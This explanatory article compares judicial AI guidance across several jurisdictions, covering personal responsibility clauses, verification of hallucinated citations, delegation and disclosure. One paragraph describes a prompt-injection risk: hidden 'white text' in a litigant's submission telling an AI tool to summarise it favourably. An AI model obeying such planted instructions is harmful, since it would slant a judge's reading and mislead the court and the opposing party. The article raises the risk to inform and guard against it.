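# Personal Responsibility Clauses and the Judge's Duty to Verify AI Output

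## What personal responsibility clauses say

A personal responsibility clause makes a judge accountable for everything issued in the judge's name, including text from an AI tool. Judges in England and Wales are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Court authorities in other countries have written similar clauses.

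These clauses respond to two worries. The first is that chatbots sometimes present false output as fact (hallucination), which in legal work may mean citing a case, statute or quotation that does not exist (a fabricated authority). The second is that judges may delegate their decisions to AI. Judges have long had help from law clerks and other staff in chambers (the judge's office), which counts as assistance as long as the judge decides the issues. It becomes delegation when someone or something else settles an issue that the judge is supposed to decide. Whether one sentence about responsibility can guard against both problems depends a good deal on what "responsible" means, and court authorities do not all use the word in the same way.

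### How a language model invents a citation

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals, produces text by predicting which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text until it predicts well. Given a question, the model estimates how probable each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

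Case citations follow a rigid format, which for modern English cases consists of the party names, a year in square brackets, a court abbreviation and a number. A model trained on thousands of citations can easily generate another in the same format, and the prediction step doesn't compare it with a list of real cases. The most probable continuation is usually correct for a famous case, which appears often in the training text, but for an obscure point of law, or one that no court has decided, it can combine familiar surnames with a plausible number. Invented quotations arise in the same way, because a model can produce a sentence in a particular judge's style that the judge never wrote.

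The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that public chatbots "do not provide answers from authoritative databases"; they give the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer. It also warns that the sources a chatbot cites may be hallucinations, so asking the chatbot where it found a case does not count as verification. Verification means checking the output against authoritative sources and the case record before relying on it. Many newer tools search the web or a legal database first and pass the results to the model. This reduces the number of invented cases, but the model still generates its description of a real case by prediction, and that description can be wrong.

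### The English guidance, 2023 to 2026

The clause first appeared on 12 December 2023, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023), under the heading "Take Responsibility". In the next sentence, the guidance stated that judges need not, in general, describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. It then added that generative AI could be "a potentially useful secondary tool" for judges who followed the guidance. The clause was therefore originally part of a permission for judges to use the tools, mostly without telling anyone, while remaining responsible for the output.

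The second version of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), issued on 14 April 2025, kept the clause word for word and added "hallucination" to the glossary. The 2023 text had described the problem without using the term. The new version also introduced Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a private chatbot on judges' own devices that keeps data secure but can still invent cases, and applied all of the guidance to it.

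The third and current version left the clause unchanged, but the judiciary inserted a new duty between the sentence on personal responsibility and the one on not having to describe preparatory work: "Judges must always read the underlying documents." It added that AI tools may assist but "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". This is the largest change between versions, since a judge who relied on an accurate AI summary of a witness statement without reading the statement could have complied with the April text but not with the October one. The copy now online is dated 8 October 2025. *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, which the immigration law service EIN posted when the guidance came out, reproduces the guidance with the same clause but the date 31 October.

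The October version also ties personal responsibility to a newer danger, "white text", which is formatted so that a computer can read it but a person cannot. A litigant could use it to hide an instruction in a submission telling any AI tool to summarise the submission favourably. A judge who had read the submission would not see the hidden words but could notice that the summary was slanted.

The duty to check appears under a different heading from the personal responsibility clause. In all three versions, the accuracy of information from an AI tool "must be checked before it is used or relied upon". The sentence doesn't specify who must check, so on its wording a judicial assistant could do all of it. In October 2025 the judiciary added that judges who use AI to remind themselves of law they already know should still check the final material against "maintained authoritative legal sources".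 The guidance is stricter for lawyers. It treats responsibility and accuracy separately for judges, but a single sentence makes lawyers responsible for what they put before the court and gives them a professional obligation to ensure that it is accurate.

The guidance applies to clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff as well as to judges, but the personal responsibility clause names only judicial office holders. If staff use AI in their work for a judge, the judge "should discuss it with them" to make sure they use the tools appropriately and take steps to reduce the risks. The guidance uses "must" for checking and reading, but only "should" for this discussion. A judge who discussed AI use with a clerk in January and signed the clerk's AI-assisted draft in June would have followed this part of the guidance, but would still answer for the draft.

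On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published a companion to the guidance, its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which refers to October 2025 as the guidance's latest update. The statement goes further than the guidance on two points. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judge responsible must review, verify and approve any AI output that goes into judicial work, and that the judge remains "fully accountable". According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement also prohibits AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion.

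These stricter terms bind individual judges less clearly than their wording suggests. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary describes the statement as a guide for senior judges who work with officials on adopting AI, and says it complements the guidance without overlapping it. One of its rules does affect every judge in practice. As Rose noted, judges may use only approved tools, which must have web access disabled, so someone has to look up citations on the open web separately.

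### The American interim guidance

A task force of judges and court staff drew up interim guidance on AI for United States federal judges, and it went out to the whole federal judiciary on 31 July 2025. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the courts did not publish it. The public account of the guidance is a letter of 21 October 2025 from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) to Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Grassley had been asking about two judges' error-ridden orders, which staff had drafted with AI, according to *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026).

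Robert Conrad, the office's director, wrote that under the guidance users should "review and independently verify all AI-generated content or output". Judges, other users and the people who approve the use of AI are all accountable for work done with its help, whereas the English clause makes only the office holder accountable. A law clerk who uses a chatbot is therefore accountable, and so, apparently, is whoever approved the chatbot. The judge is still accountable too, but the letter does not explain how each person's accountability relates to the others'.

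Conrad also reported a caution against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including decision-making and the adjudication of cases. The English guidance has nothing so direct. Its nearest equivalent is the line about engagement with evidence, and an express prohibition came only with the 2026 position statement. Another recommendation is to use "extreme caution" when AI helps with novel legal questions. These questions warrant particular care because a judge can check a chatbot's answer on a settled point against the leading case, but has no authoritative source for checking an answer to a novel question. That answer may be the model's own extrapolation even if every citation is real and correctly quoted.

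The American text is worded more softly than the English one. In the letter's description it "recommends", "reminds" and "cautions", and Conrad called it a set of "temporary guideposts" pending more permanent policy. The task force asks users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom, while the English judiciary's starting position is that judges generally need not disclose it. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) cites the Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez as saying that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own rules on AI. In September 2026 the task force's chairman, the appeals judge Sidney Thomas, indicated that further work might appear within a year, according to InternetUA.

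Unofficial guidelines for American judges also contain a clause almost identical to the English one. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, 2025), published in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, states that judicial officers are responsible for orders, opinions and other materials "which are produced in their name". The next sentence begins with "Accordingly" and requires verification whenever AI has been used, which presents the duty to check as a consequence of the responsibility. The English guidance states both without explicitly connecting them.

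### Brazil and Canada

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which regulates the administration of the country's courts, set rules for the development, governance, auditing, monitoring and responsible use of AI in the judiciary in Resolution 615 (CNJ, 2025). The council allows generative AI to draft judicial decisions. This goes well beyond what the English judiciary recommends, since its guidance lists legal analysis among the tasks unsuited to public chatbots, but the Brazilian responsibility clause is fuller. Itabira Online quoted the clause when the council approved the rules on 18 February 2025. The judge must give a draft "interpretação, verificação e revisão" (interpretation, verification and revision) and "permanecerá integralmente responsável pelas decisões tomadas e pelas informações nelas contidas" (will remain fully responsible for the decisions taken and for the information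 in them).

The last phrase separates the decision from the information in it, which the English clause covers together as "material". A judge can reach the right result and support it with an invented case, and in Brazil the judge is responsible for both the result and the false information. The wording also explicitly assigns the checking to the judge, as the English position statement would do twenty months later. It leaves open how much interpretation and revision a machine-written draft needs before the decision is the judge's own. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the council member who oversaw the rules, promised that nobody would be judged by a robot, but a judge who spends a few minutes reading a draft, finds it convincing and signs it has arguably interpreted, verified and revised it.

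*Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), written for the Canadian Judicial Council, opens with a preamble headed "No delegation of judicial decision-making". Its central point, according to the law firm Torys in *AI will not be judging you*, is that AI cannot supplant judges' "exclusive responsibility for decision-making". According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), the Quebec courts' joint guidelines of September 2026 also call judging the "exclusive responsibility" of judges. They allow generative AI for some supporting tasks but not as a replacement for judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation.

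Personal responsibility for a document means answering for it, whoever did the work. It differs from exclusive responsibility for a task, which means being the only person who may perform it. A managing editor, for example, is personally responsible for a newspaper without writing every article.

### Blame, checking and deciding

A clause that makes a judge responsible for a ruling may therefore mean one or more of three things: that the judge bears the blame if the ruling is wrong, that the judge has checked its contents, or that the judge has decided the case. People often use "responsible" without distinguishing these meanings. In traditional practice the three mostly went together, because a judge who had worked through the papers and written the ruling had checked its contents and decided the case in the process.

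When a judge uses AI, deciding a case and checking the ruling can become separate tasks. Suppose a judge in a contract dispute reads the evidence, decides that the seller broke the contract, and asks a chatbot to write up the reasons. The draft cites a case that does not exist, and the judge signs it without checking the citation. Another judge gives the chatbot both sides' papers and asks who should win. The chatbot answers that the seller's witness is unreliable and drafts a ruling for the buyer. The judge looks up every citation, compares every quotation with its source, finds no mistakes and signs, but the chatbot chose which witness to believe. Both judges are responsible for the rulings they signed.

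Taken alone, the English sentence only assigns blame. It identifies who answers for the material, and a judge cannot really disobey it, any more than a car's registered owner can disobey the rule that makes the owner liable for parking fines. The neighbouring sentences, on checking accuracy and reading the documents, contain the duties a judge can breach. Even a judge who reads the documents may not do the deciding, since the second judge might have read all of them before putting the question to the chatbot. The Canadian preamble and the American caution about core functions do address deciding. The Brazilian clause combines blame with checking, and its word "interpretation" partly covers deciding as well.

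### Appeal and discipline

None of this wording specifies what happens when a judge fails to check AI output. The English guidance attaches no penalty. In the American letter, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts explains at some length how courts can sanction lawyers and litigants for bad filings, but describes no sanction for a judge who skips verification. Any consequences have to come from elsewhere, and legal systems generally offer two routes.

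A party who lost a case can appeal, asking a higher court to correct a legal error, meaning a mistake of law or fact. The higher court can uphold the ruling, change it or send the case back for a fresh decision. The judge who made the error ordinarily suffers no penalty. Discipline begins with a complaint to a conduct body, such as a commission or council that investigates judges, which decides whether the judge's behaviour broke the rules of judicial conduct. It can impose consequences that range from advice or a reprimand to, in some systems, a recommendation of removal, but it cannot change who won the case. Conduct bodies usually decline complaints that merely dispute a ruling, because a judge who could be punished for getting the law wrong would have reason to rule cautiously or to please whoever does the punishing.

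An order that cites an invented case doesn't fit neatly into this division. If other, genuine authorities support the result, a higher court may uphold the order, and if nobody appeals, no higher court will examine it. A conduct body could in principle discipline the judge for failing to check the citation even where the outcome was right, provided it treats the failure as careless behaviour and not just a mistake of law. Delegation is harder to detect through appeal or discipline. Anyone can look up a false citation, but a ruling that a chatbot in effect decided may contain no errors, and under the English guidance the judge generally has no obligation to describe how the ruling was produced.

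## The view that answering for the result is enough

Some judges think that a personal responsibility clause needs few other rules, because a judge who has to answer for every line of a ruling already has good reason to check it, whatever tool or assistant helped. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, took this position three months before the English guidance appeared. Ashfords' *Lord Justice of Appeal uses ChatGPT and put it in his judgment* (2023) reports that on 14 September 2023 Birss told a Law Society conference that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment. He already knew the answer, saw that the paragraph was right and used it. "I'm taking full personal responsibility for what I put in my judgment," he added, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judge finds ChatGPT ‘jolly useful’*.

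Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told* lists Birss and Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, among the senior judges who backed the original guidance. In *AI*, a speech to Manchester lawyers, Vos (2024) called the guidance's messages "very simple" and summarised one as "you are responsible for your work product, not ChatGPT". In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) gave three core rules: understand what a language model does, keep private data out of public models, and check the output before using it for anything. He said these were "not rocket-science" and would be obvious to a qualified lawyer.

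In the United States, Chief Justice Mary Jane Theis of Illinois came closest to saying that no new rules were needed. When the Illinois Supreme Court announced its AI policy, which took effect in January 2025, she said that "our current rules are sufficient to govern its use", though the court would keep reassessing them. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Supreme Court Announces Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy applies the existing code of judicial conduct to AI in full.

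### The case for a general clause

Detailed rules about AI describe current tools, which change quickly. A rule about who answers for a ruling mentions no tool, so new software doesn't make it wrong. The English judiciary has revised its guidance twice without changing the sentence on responsibility, while other parts have become outdated. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) quoted the guidance's statement that public chatbots remember every question and can use the information to answer other people. Soon after the post was published, an AI expert sent in a chatbot's answer that this was untrue of the major services. The blogger could see no way to check that answer except by asking another chatbot. Judges were responsible for their rulings whether or not the statement was true.

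Dixon and five co-authors, who wrote the Sedona guidelines for American judges, seem to have expected this problem. They dated their statement that no known tool had fully solved hallucination ("as of February 2025") and asked for regular updates, but they did not date the sentence about responsibility. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) was optimistic in saying that events had "largely" falsified the sceptics' belief that AI would never stop inventing case names. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a federal judge in Michigan accused the government of citing a case that was probably AI-generated.

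A clause can also lose some of its value without any change in its wording. Vos warned in the 2025 speech that people might one day become unable to second-guess or even check a machine's suggestions. Local Government Lawyer's *Seven key insights* quotes Birss as unwilling to bet against AI making better decisions than a human in cases with very large quantities of data. Judges would then remain responsible for material they could not properly assess.

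Another argument is that a clause about the finished ruling protects judicial independence because it leaves the method to the judge. Judges must be free to decide cases without pressure from ministers or court managers. How a judge reads the papers, researches the law and drafts the ruling is close to the decision itself, so anyone who can dictate the method may gain some influence over the outcome. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) attribute the American courts' cautious and fragmented approach to AI partly to an emphasis on judicial autonomy, along with decentralised governance and early trouble with risk assessment tools.

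This argument is stronger against some rules than others. An instruction to rely on a particular program's summaries could affect how a judge sees a case, but an instruction to look up every citation favours neither side. The English guidance already tells judges to use work devices for AI and to read the underlying documents, so the judiciary evidently doesn't leave method entirely to the judge. Independence can also mean independence from the software. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), a guide by a Louisiana appeal judge who co-wrote the Sedona guidelines, calls the "human in the loop" essential to judicial independence. If administrators leave judges alone, judges can rely on a chatbot as heavily as they like, and it may take a rule to prevent that.

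The clause also prevents judges from excusing an error by blaming a clerk or program. Only the judge has authority to make the order, and the parties have no say in which clerk or program helps in chambers. If the judge could pass the blame to the helper, the losing party would have nobody to hold to account. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) quotes Birss as calling it "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI when apologising for citing a case that doesn't exist.

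A judge who knows that blaming the AI will not excuse an error has a reason to check its output beforehand. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the error is to be found and what happens if it is, and a general responsibility clause settles neither. The wording of the clause also matters. In the speech *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, points out that Brazil's clause covers AI tools that judges subscribe to themselves, but finds no equivalent liability for the approved tools that courts provide. On that reading, a Brazilian judge misled by an official tool might have an excuse that an English judge would not.

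### The law clerk comparison

Supporters of a general clause can also say that it extends an old practice. Law clerks research the law, summarise the papers and often write a first draft, and the judge who signs the draft answers for it. If AI is one more helper, the same rule covers it.

Judges who use AI often compare it to a law clerk. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and another of the Sedona authors, uses an AI tool to produce case timelines. He told Wu (2026), in the Washington Post article *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that his clerks would otherwise be "wasting" up to an hour on each one. Birss uploads finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies, and noted that clerks and assistants can do a similar job, though not in seconds. Schlegel tells judges to treat AI like a first-year law clerk and double-check everything,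 according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*.

The comparison is weaker when a judge needs to find out whether a helper is wrong. A judge can ask a clerk where a case came from, and the clerk can open the law report at the right page or admit to having misremembered. A chatbot's answer to the same question may be another prediction. Some tools narrow this gap by linking each statement to a document, which helps only if the judge opens the link. Schlegel uses AI to search long case records partly because the results cite directly to the record.

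A judge can also train and discipline a clerk more effectively than a chatbot. A clerk who has handed in a false citation will probably be careful for the rest of the year, and can lose the job or a reference by doing it again. A chatbot faces no such penalty, and a judge's correction may have no effect after the conversation ends. Judges also learn how far to trust a particular clerk, partly because a clerk who doesn't understand the work tends to sound unsure. AI tools can sound confident when they are wrong, as Schlegel warns in the guide. The English judge James Mellor, who spoke on the same panel as Birss, described AI documents that look very convincing until a reader who knows the area realises the cases are invented.

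The reply is that the judge's duty never depended on the helper's accountability. A litigant who loses because of a clerk's mistake is not entitled to an explanation from the clerk. The judge owes the parties a sound ruling whether the clerk is skilled or careless, so replacing the clerk with a program does not reduce that duty.

This view seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't address how much checking a judge must do. A judge who gets citations from a chatbot must do more to be confident of them than one who gets the same citations from an experienced clerk, who had strong reasons to do the work properly. Schlegel accordingly compares AI with a beginner and wants every citation checked, which is more than many judges would ask of a trusted clerk's draft. The old practice of relying on clerks therefore supports the English clause on who is responsible, but it doesn't show that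 the same amount of checking is enough for AI.

A judge may also rely on a clerk and a chatbot together. Staff had used AI to draft the faulty federal orders that Senator Grassley asked about, so the judges could have questioned and trained the people who used it. Supporters of AI take this as a reason to teach people to use it. David Kemp, who teaches generative AI at Rutgers Law School, called the idea that interns can't use AI a "knee-jerk reaction" in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Schlegel told Axios that courts had not given up video hearings "because one lawyer showed up as a cat".

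The comparison with clerks gives little guidance on delegation. A judge may adopt a result that a clerk recommends, and the clause doesn't specify how much thought the judge must give it first. The judges who favour general rules do set their own limits. Birss says that AI helps with his judgments but is "not judging the case". Schlegel rules out using it for decision-making, because people want a human being "struggling through the difficulties of a case". Vos expects machines to decide many routine disputes eventually, but only with the parties' informed consent and after public debate and legislation. However, they set these limits in speeches and interviews, and a judge could comply with a bare responsibility clause without knowing about them.

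### Whether judges should disclose their use of AI

People who think answering for the result is enough usually don't call for a general duty to disclose AI use. They hold the judge fully responsible for a ruling however it was produced, and nobody expects a judge to mark the paragraphs that a clerk drafted. A duty to disclose AI would also have to distinguish a spelling check from a machine-written analysis, which would require the sort of detailed rule that supporters of a general clause want to avoid. The English guidance imposes no general duty, and Dixon and the other Sedona authors mention disclosure only as something that local rules may require. Birss told a conference about using ChatGPT but did not tell the readers of the judgment.

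Critics object that if judges only have to answer for the result, nobody outside chambers can see whether they checked it. A ruling with twenty correct citations looks the same whether the judge looked up all twenty or none. Emma Haywood, a technology solicitor writing in the Law Gazette, praised Birss for choosing a task he could verify and for remaining accountable, but thought he had missed an opportunity for transparency. Briggs wants "complete transparency" about how far AI assists or replaces judges, so that their use of it does not diverge from what the public expects. Many rulings could be affected, as the Washington Post's *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026) cites a Northwestern University study which found that over 60% of federal judges use AI in their judicial work.

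Supporters can reply that the public has never been able to watch a judge work, and instead tests judgments by their published reasons. If the reasons are bad, the losing party can attack them and a higher court can reject them, whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft.

A federal appeal decided in February 2026 gives some support to both sides. Rodriguez had blocked a Texas law against paid "vote harvesting", in which campaign workers seek votes from people in the presence of their ballots. In *La Union del Pueblo Entero versus Gregory W. Abbott*, Jones (2026) reversed that ruling for the appeal court. Jones noted in a footnote that Rodriguez had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI on parts of a Texas election case, but added, "Whether it was this case is uncertain." The appeal court did not need to know, because it interpreted the statute itself and rejected Rodriguez's reasoning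 on ordinary legal grounds. But Jones also warned in the footnote against letting the public think that federal judges outsource their judgment to AI, and readers of the ruling could not tell whether the hint about Rodriguez was fair.

Legal Tech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) replied that the newspaper article showed Rodriguez using AI wisely and responsibly. Rodriguez had been unusually open about it. His article *Judging AI*, in the legal journal *Judicature*, describes how his chambers tested AI on finding exhibits, summarising testimony and producing a rough draft of an opinion. Other judges may conclude from the footnote that saying nothing is safer, which is an argument against leaving disclosure to each judge.

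Published reasons are also a limited test, because readers can check the law and the logic but can't tell whether the judge read a witness statement or only a summary of it. Reasons that sound thorough don't prove that the judge read the statement, since language models are good at writing them.

Briggs describes a compromise in Brazil. Judges there may choose whether to mention AI in a written decision, but the court's internal system must automatically register its use. An investigator could later find out which rulings involved AI, even if the rulings themselves didn't mention it, but could not tell from the record whether the judge had checked the output.

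A notice in the ruling can be just as uninformative. Haywood describes a Dutch court that settled three questions of fact, including the average lifespan of solar panels, "partly with the help of ChatGPT". The court didn't say which version or prompts it used, or how much weight it gave the answers. Still, Haywood could criticise the method only because the court had mentioned it.

### Judges who explained their use of AI

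A few judges have gone further and defended their use of AI in the ruling itself. Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, did so in a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". In a concurrence, a separate opinion agreeing with the result, he suggested that chatbots "might—might—inform the interpretive analysis", as beSpacific's *Law Clerk vs. AI?* reports. Because the opinion was published, other judges and lawyers could examine his reasoning and disagree with it.

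The fullest British example is McNall (2025), in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, a tax tribunal ruling of 22 August 2025. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes it as apparently the first published UK decision of its kind. Taxpayers in eleven appeals, with about £15 million at stake, wanted the tax authority to hand over more documents. Judge Christopher McNall granted part of the application and added a section on AI, which the guidance did not require.

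McNall had used AI "principally" to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with AI. He said the case suited this approach because it was a self-contained procedural dispute that he could decide on written submissions, with no witnesses whose honesty he had to assess. "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material," he wrote, and he added that he alone had weighed the arguments. He cited an earlier tax case, *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, for the principle that it must be clear from a fair reading of a decision that the judge brought independent judgment to the issues.

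The parties could check part of this account. McNall listed the five sets of submissions he had considered, and because the parties' own lawyers had written them, the parties were well placed to notice if a bad summary had misled him. He also took a middle course between their positions on two categories of documents, which is some evidence of independent thought, though a chatbot can propose a compromise too. They had to take his word for the rest. He did not explain how he compared the summaries with the originals, and "principally" leaves room for other uses he did not describe. A similar statement would be harder to check in a case with live witnesses, because the parties would have no document of their own to compare with the judge's impression of a witness.

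## The view that the required checks must be written down

Critics of general clauses argue that an instruction to be responsible guides nobody until it specifies who checks what, when, and what record is kept. McNall wrote that he had satisfied himself that his AI summaries were accurate, but the guidance had not told him how to do that, and another judge could write the same sentence after skimming two pages. Even an explicit duty to verify can omit some of these details. The English one, for example, doesn't specify who must check.

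Senator Grassley is the most prominent supporter of written checks. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* quotes him asking every judge in America to "formalize measures to prevent the misuse of AI in their chambers". His letter to Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, suggests what he meant. According to Above the Law's *Senator Wants To Know How All These Fake Cites Ended Up* (2025), Grassley asked what review the judge, chambers staff and court staff had each carried out before a faulty order went out, including cite-checking and review of statutory quotations and the identification of the parties. A judge with only a responsibility clause to work from would struggle to answer.

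### Two judges' chambers rules

Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October that a second law clerk must now independently review every draft opinion and order before it reaches him. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach the copies to the final draft.

The printing rule is a good defence against invented cases, because a clerk can't print a case that isn't on Westlaw. It also makes false quotations easy to find if somebody reads the printout. It doesn't help with errors about the case record, which Wingate's order also contained. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that the order named the wrong parties and included allegations that were not in the complaint. The second clerk might catch such errors, but only by comparing the draft with the court file, a task that Wingate's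 letter doesn't specifically assign.

A second clerk's review also can't show that the judge engaged with the reasoning. Both clerks can approve a draft with twenty genuine citations, and the judge can sign it after reading only the last page. The extra review might even make this more likely, since an approved draft with many citations looks safe to sign.

Another gap in the new procedure is that it adds a reviewer to a process the faulty order skipped. Wingate's chambers already had several levels of review, but the order was an early draft that reached the public docket without going through them. A docketing rule, which Wingate did not describe, would address the failure more directly. For example, the clerk's office could refuse any order that arrived without the printed cases and the judge's approval of the final version.

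FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* reports that Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge whose order Grassley was also investigating, had prohibited generative AI for legal research and drafting, but only by word of mouth, and an intern used ChatGPT anyway. Neals then put the ban in a "written unequivocal policy" for all clerks and interns, to last until the federal courts issue definitive rules. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* adds that he introduced a multi-level review of opinions.

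Writing the ban down helps with newcomers who never heard the spoken version or assumed it had exceptions. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who has written guidelines for her own chambers, told Bloomberg Government that law students now arrive having learned to write with generative AI and may think "that's fine". A ban that staff obey also keeps them from delegating any part of a ruling to a chatbot, which a citation check cannot do. It won't stop an intern who knows the rule and expects to get away with breaking it. The review matters more for that intern's work, because a reviewer can discover that a cited case doesn't exist without knowing who or what invented it.

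Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested AI in his chambers, encourages his staff to use it under three rules. They must clear each new tool with him, run AI work through the editing features in Microsoft Word, and check AI-generated content in a legal database, either Westlaw or Lexis. Rodriguez therefore knows which tools his staff use, but he can't tell from these rules alone which paragraphs came from those tools.

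### Approved tools and training in New York

The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) sets out an interim policy that has applied to every judge and employee since October 2025. They may use only generative AI products on an approved list, and only after an initial training course. The policy also has a personal responsibility clause, under which judges "bear the ultimate responsibility" for their opinions and orders, so the detailed rules supplement that clause.

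The approved list mainly protects confidential information. It does much less to prevent hallucination, since the first version included both Microsoft's Copilot Chat and the free version of ChatGPT. The policy warns that general-purpose programs like these are unsuitable for legal research, and that approval means only that a product is technologically safe. Yet none of its eight numbered requirements forbids a clerk from asking Copilot Chat for cases.

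Training helps a clerk who doesn't know how chatbots invent citations, because learning this gives the clerk a reason to check them. It does less for a clerk who already knows this but has half an hour left before a deadline. A certificate of completion also doesn't show that anyone checked a particular order.

The checking rule requires anyone who produces content with AI to "thoroughly review" it and make the necessary revisions. This identifies who must check, but the rule doesn't prescribe a method or require a log or sign-off. New York is stricter with lawyers. New York State Unified Court System (2026) announced that from 1 June 2026 lawyers who use AI must "carefully review" the papers they submit. An advisory committee had proposed a model rule under which a lawyer's signature would certify that the review had taken place and that the paper contained no fabricated content. The interim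 policy doesn't give a judge's signature that meaning.

The same committee wrote the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), which the court system released in January 2026. The committee planned to consider in the coming year whether the courts "can and should" monitor how their staff use AI. An appendix on judicial ethics has a more specific rule than any in the policy: judges and staff "may not rely on an AI tool" to verify that a case exists or that a quotation is accurate. The committee deliberately did not call the appendix formal guidelines, and the body of the report lists citation checking among the tasks that AI may assist. The two passages are compatible if the software flags suspicious citations and a person then opens every case. But a clerk who had read only the body of the report might rely on the software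 alone.

The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* notes that it is still unclear how courts will enforce existing ethical duties. A bill introduced in November 2026 would make fabricated authority in a judge's order grounds for discipline.

### "Reasonable steps" in California

The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required every court that allows generative AI to adopt its own written policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must require staff and judges to "take reasonable steps to verify that the material is accurate" and to correct any errors. By March 2026, most of the state's 58 superior courts had decided to allow the technology, according to Sawicki's *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (2026).

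This rule covers all use of generative AI by court staff, but it covers judges only when they are not deciding cases. Standard 10.80 covers judges who use AI for their rulings. It asks for the same reasonable steps but replaces "must" with "should", and its comment calls its contents guidelines. An employee who uses AI to draft a public notice therefore has a firmer duty to check it than a judge who uses AI to draft a judgment. Concern for judicial independence may explain the difference. Canadian Lawyer's *California Judicial Council implements rule for generative artificial intelligence use in court* reports that the task force avoided dictating how courts should use a changing technology. The task force's chair, Brad Hill, said the rule "strikes the best balance between uniformity and flexibility".

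The California standard goes further than the English guidance on work by staff. A California judge should take reasonable steps to verify AI material "prepared on their behalf by others" as well as text they generate themselves, whereas an English judge need only discuss AI use with staff.

The phrase "reasonable steps" lets the effort vary with the stakes. A judge can spend a minute on a scheduling notice and an afternoon on a judgment that removes a child from its parents. But the phrase is more useful for assessing conduct afterwards than for guiding it beforehand. A clerk with twenty citations to check can't tell from it whether to open all twenty cases, open only those that look odd, or run the draft through a program.

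Individual courts can fill this gap, because the rule lets them adopt stricter policies and define particular tasks and tools. A court can also comply by copying the required parts of the Judicial Council's model policy word for word. It then has a written policy, but its clerks may know no better what to do with the twenty citations.

### Logs and sign-off

The High Court of Kerala, in India, has gone further on record-keeping by requiring the state's lower courts to keep a detailed audit of every use of AI, including the tool and the "human verification process adopted", according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. Staff must also report errors in the output of approved tools. NDTV's *Kerala High Court bans AI tools for decision making* reports that the policy forbids judges to use AI for findings or judgments because responsibility for these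 "lies fully with the judges". SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) calls it curious that such stringent rules apply only to the district judiciary.

A log is most useful after something has gone wrong. If an invented case turns up in an order, an investigator can find out which tool produced it and what checks the staff claimed to have done. Court managers may also notice that one program causes most of the errors. Brazil's automatic register, however, contains nothing about checking. Kerala's log has a different weakness if staff write the entries themselves, because an intern who hides their use of ChatGPT from the judge will presumably also leave it out of the log.

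Craig Ball, a lawyer and expert on electronic evidence, and the appellate specialist Lynne Liberato proposed a fuller record for a Texas appeals court in *Chambers Guidance* (Ball, 2025). They recommend that staff tell the judge when they have used a language model in a draft, and that chambers keep the history of prompts and outputs.

Unlike a citation check, this history could provide evidence of whether the decision was delegated. A prompt asking for a draft that denies a motion for three stated reasons suggests that somebody had already decided the motion, while one asking which side should win suggests that nobody had. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a judge might ask a chatbot for its opinion and then spend a week thinking independently. Ball and Liberato also keep the history in chambers files, so the parties and the appeal court would not ordinarily see it.

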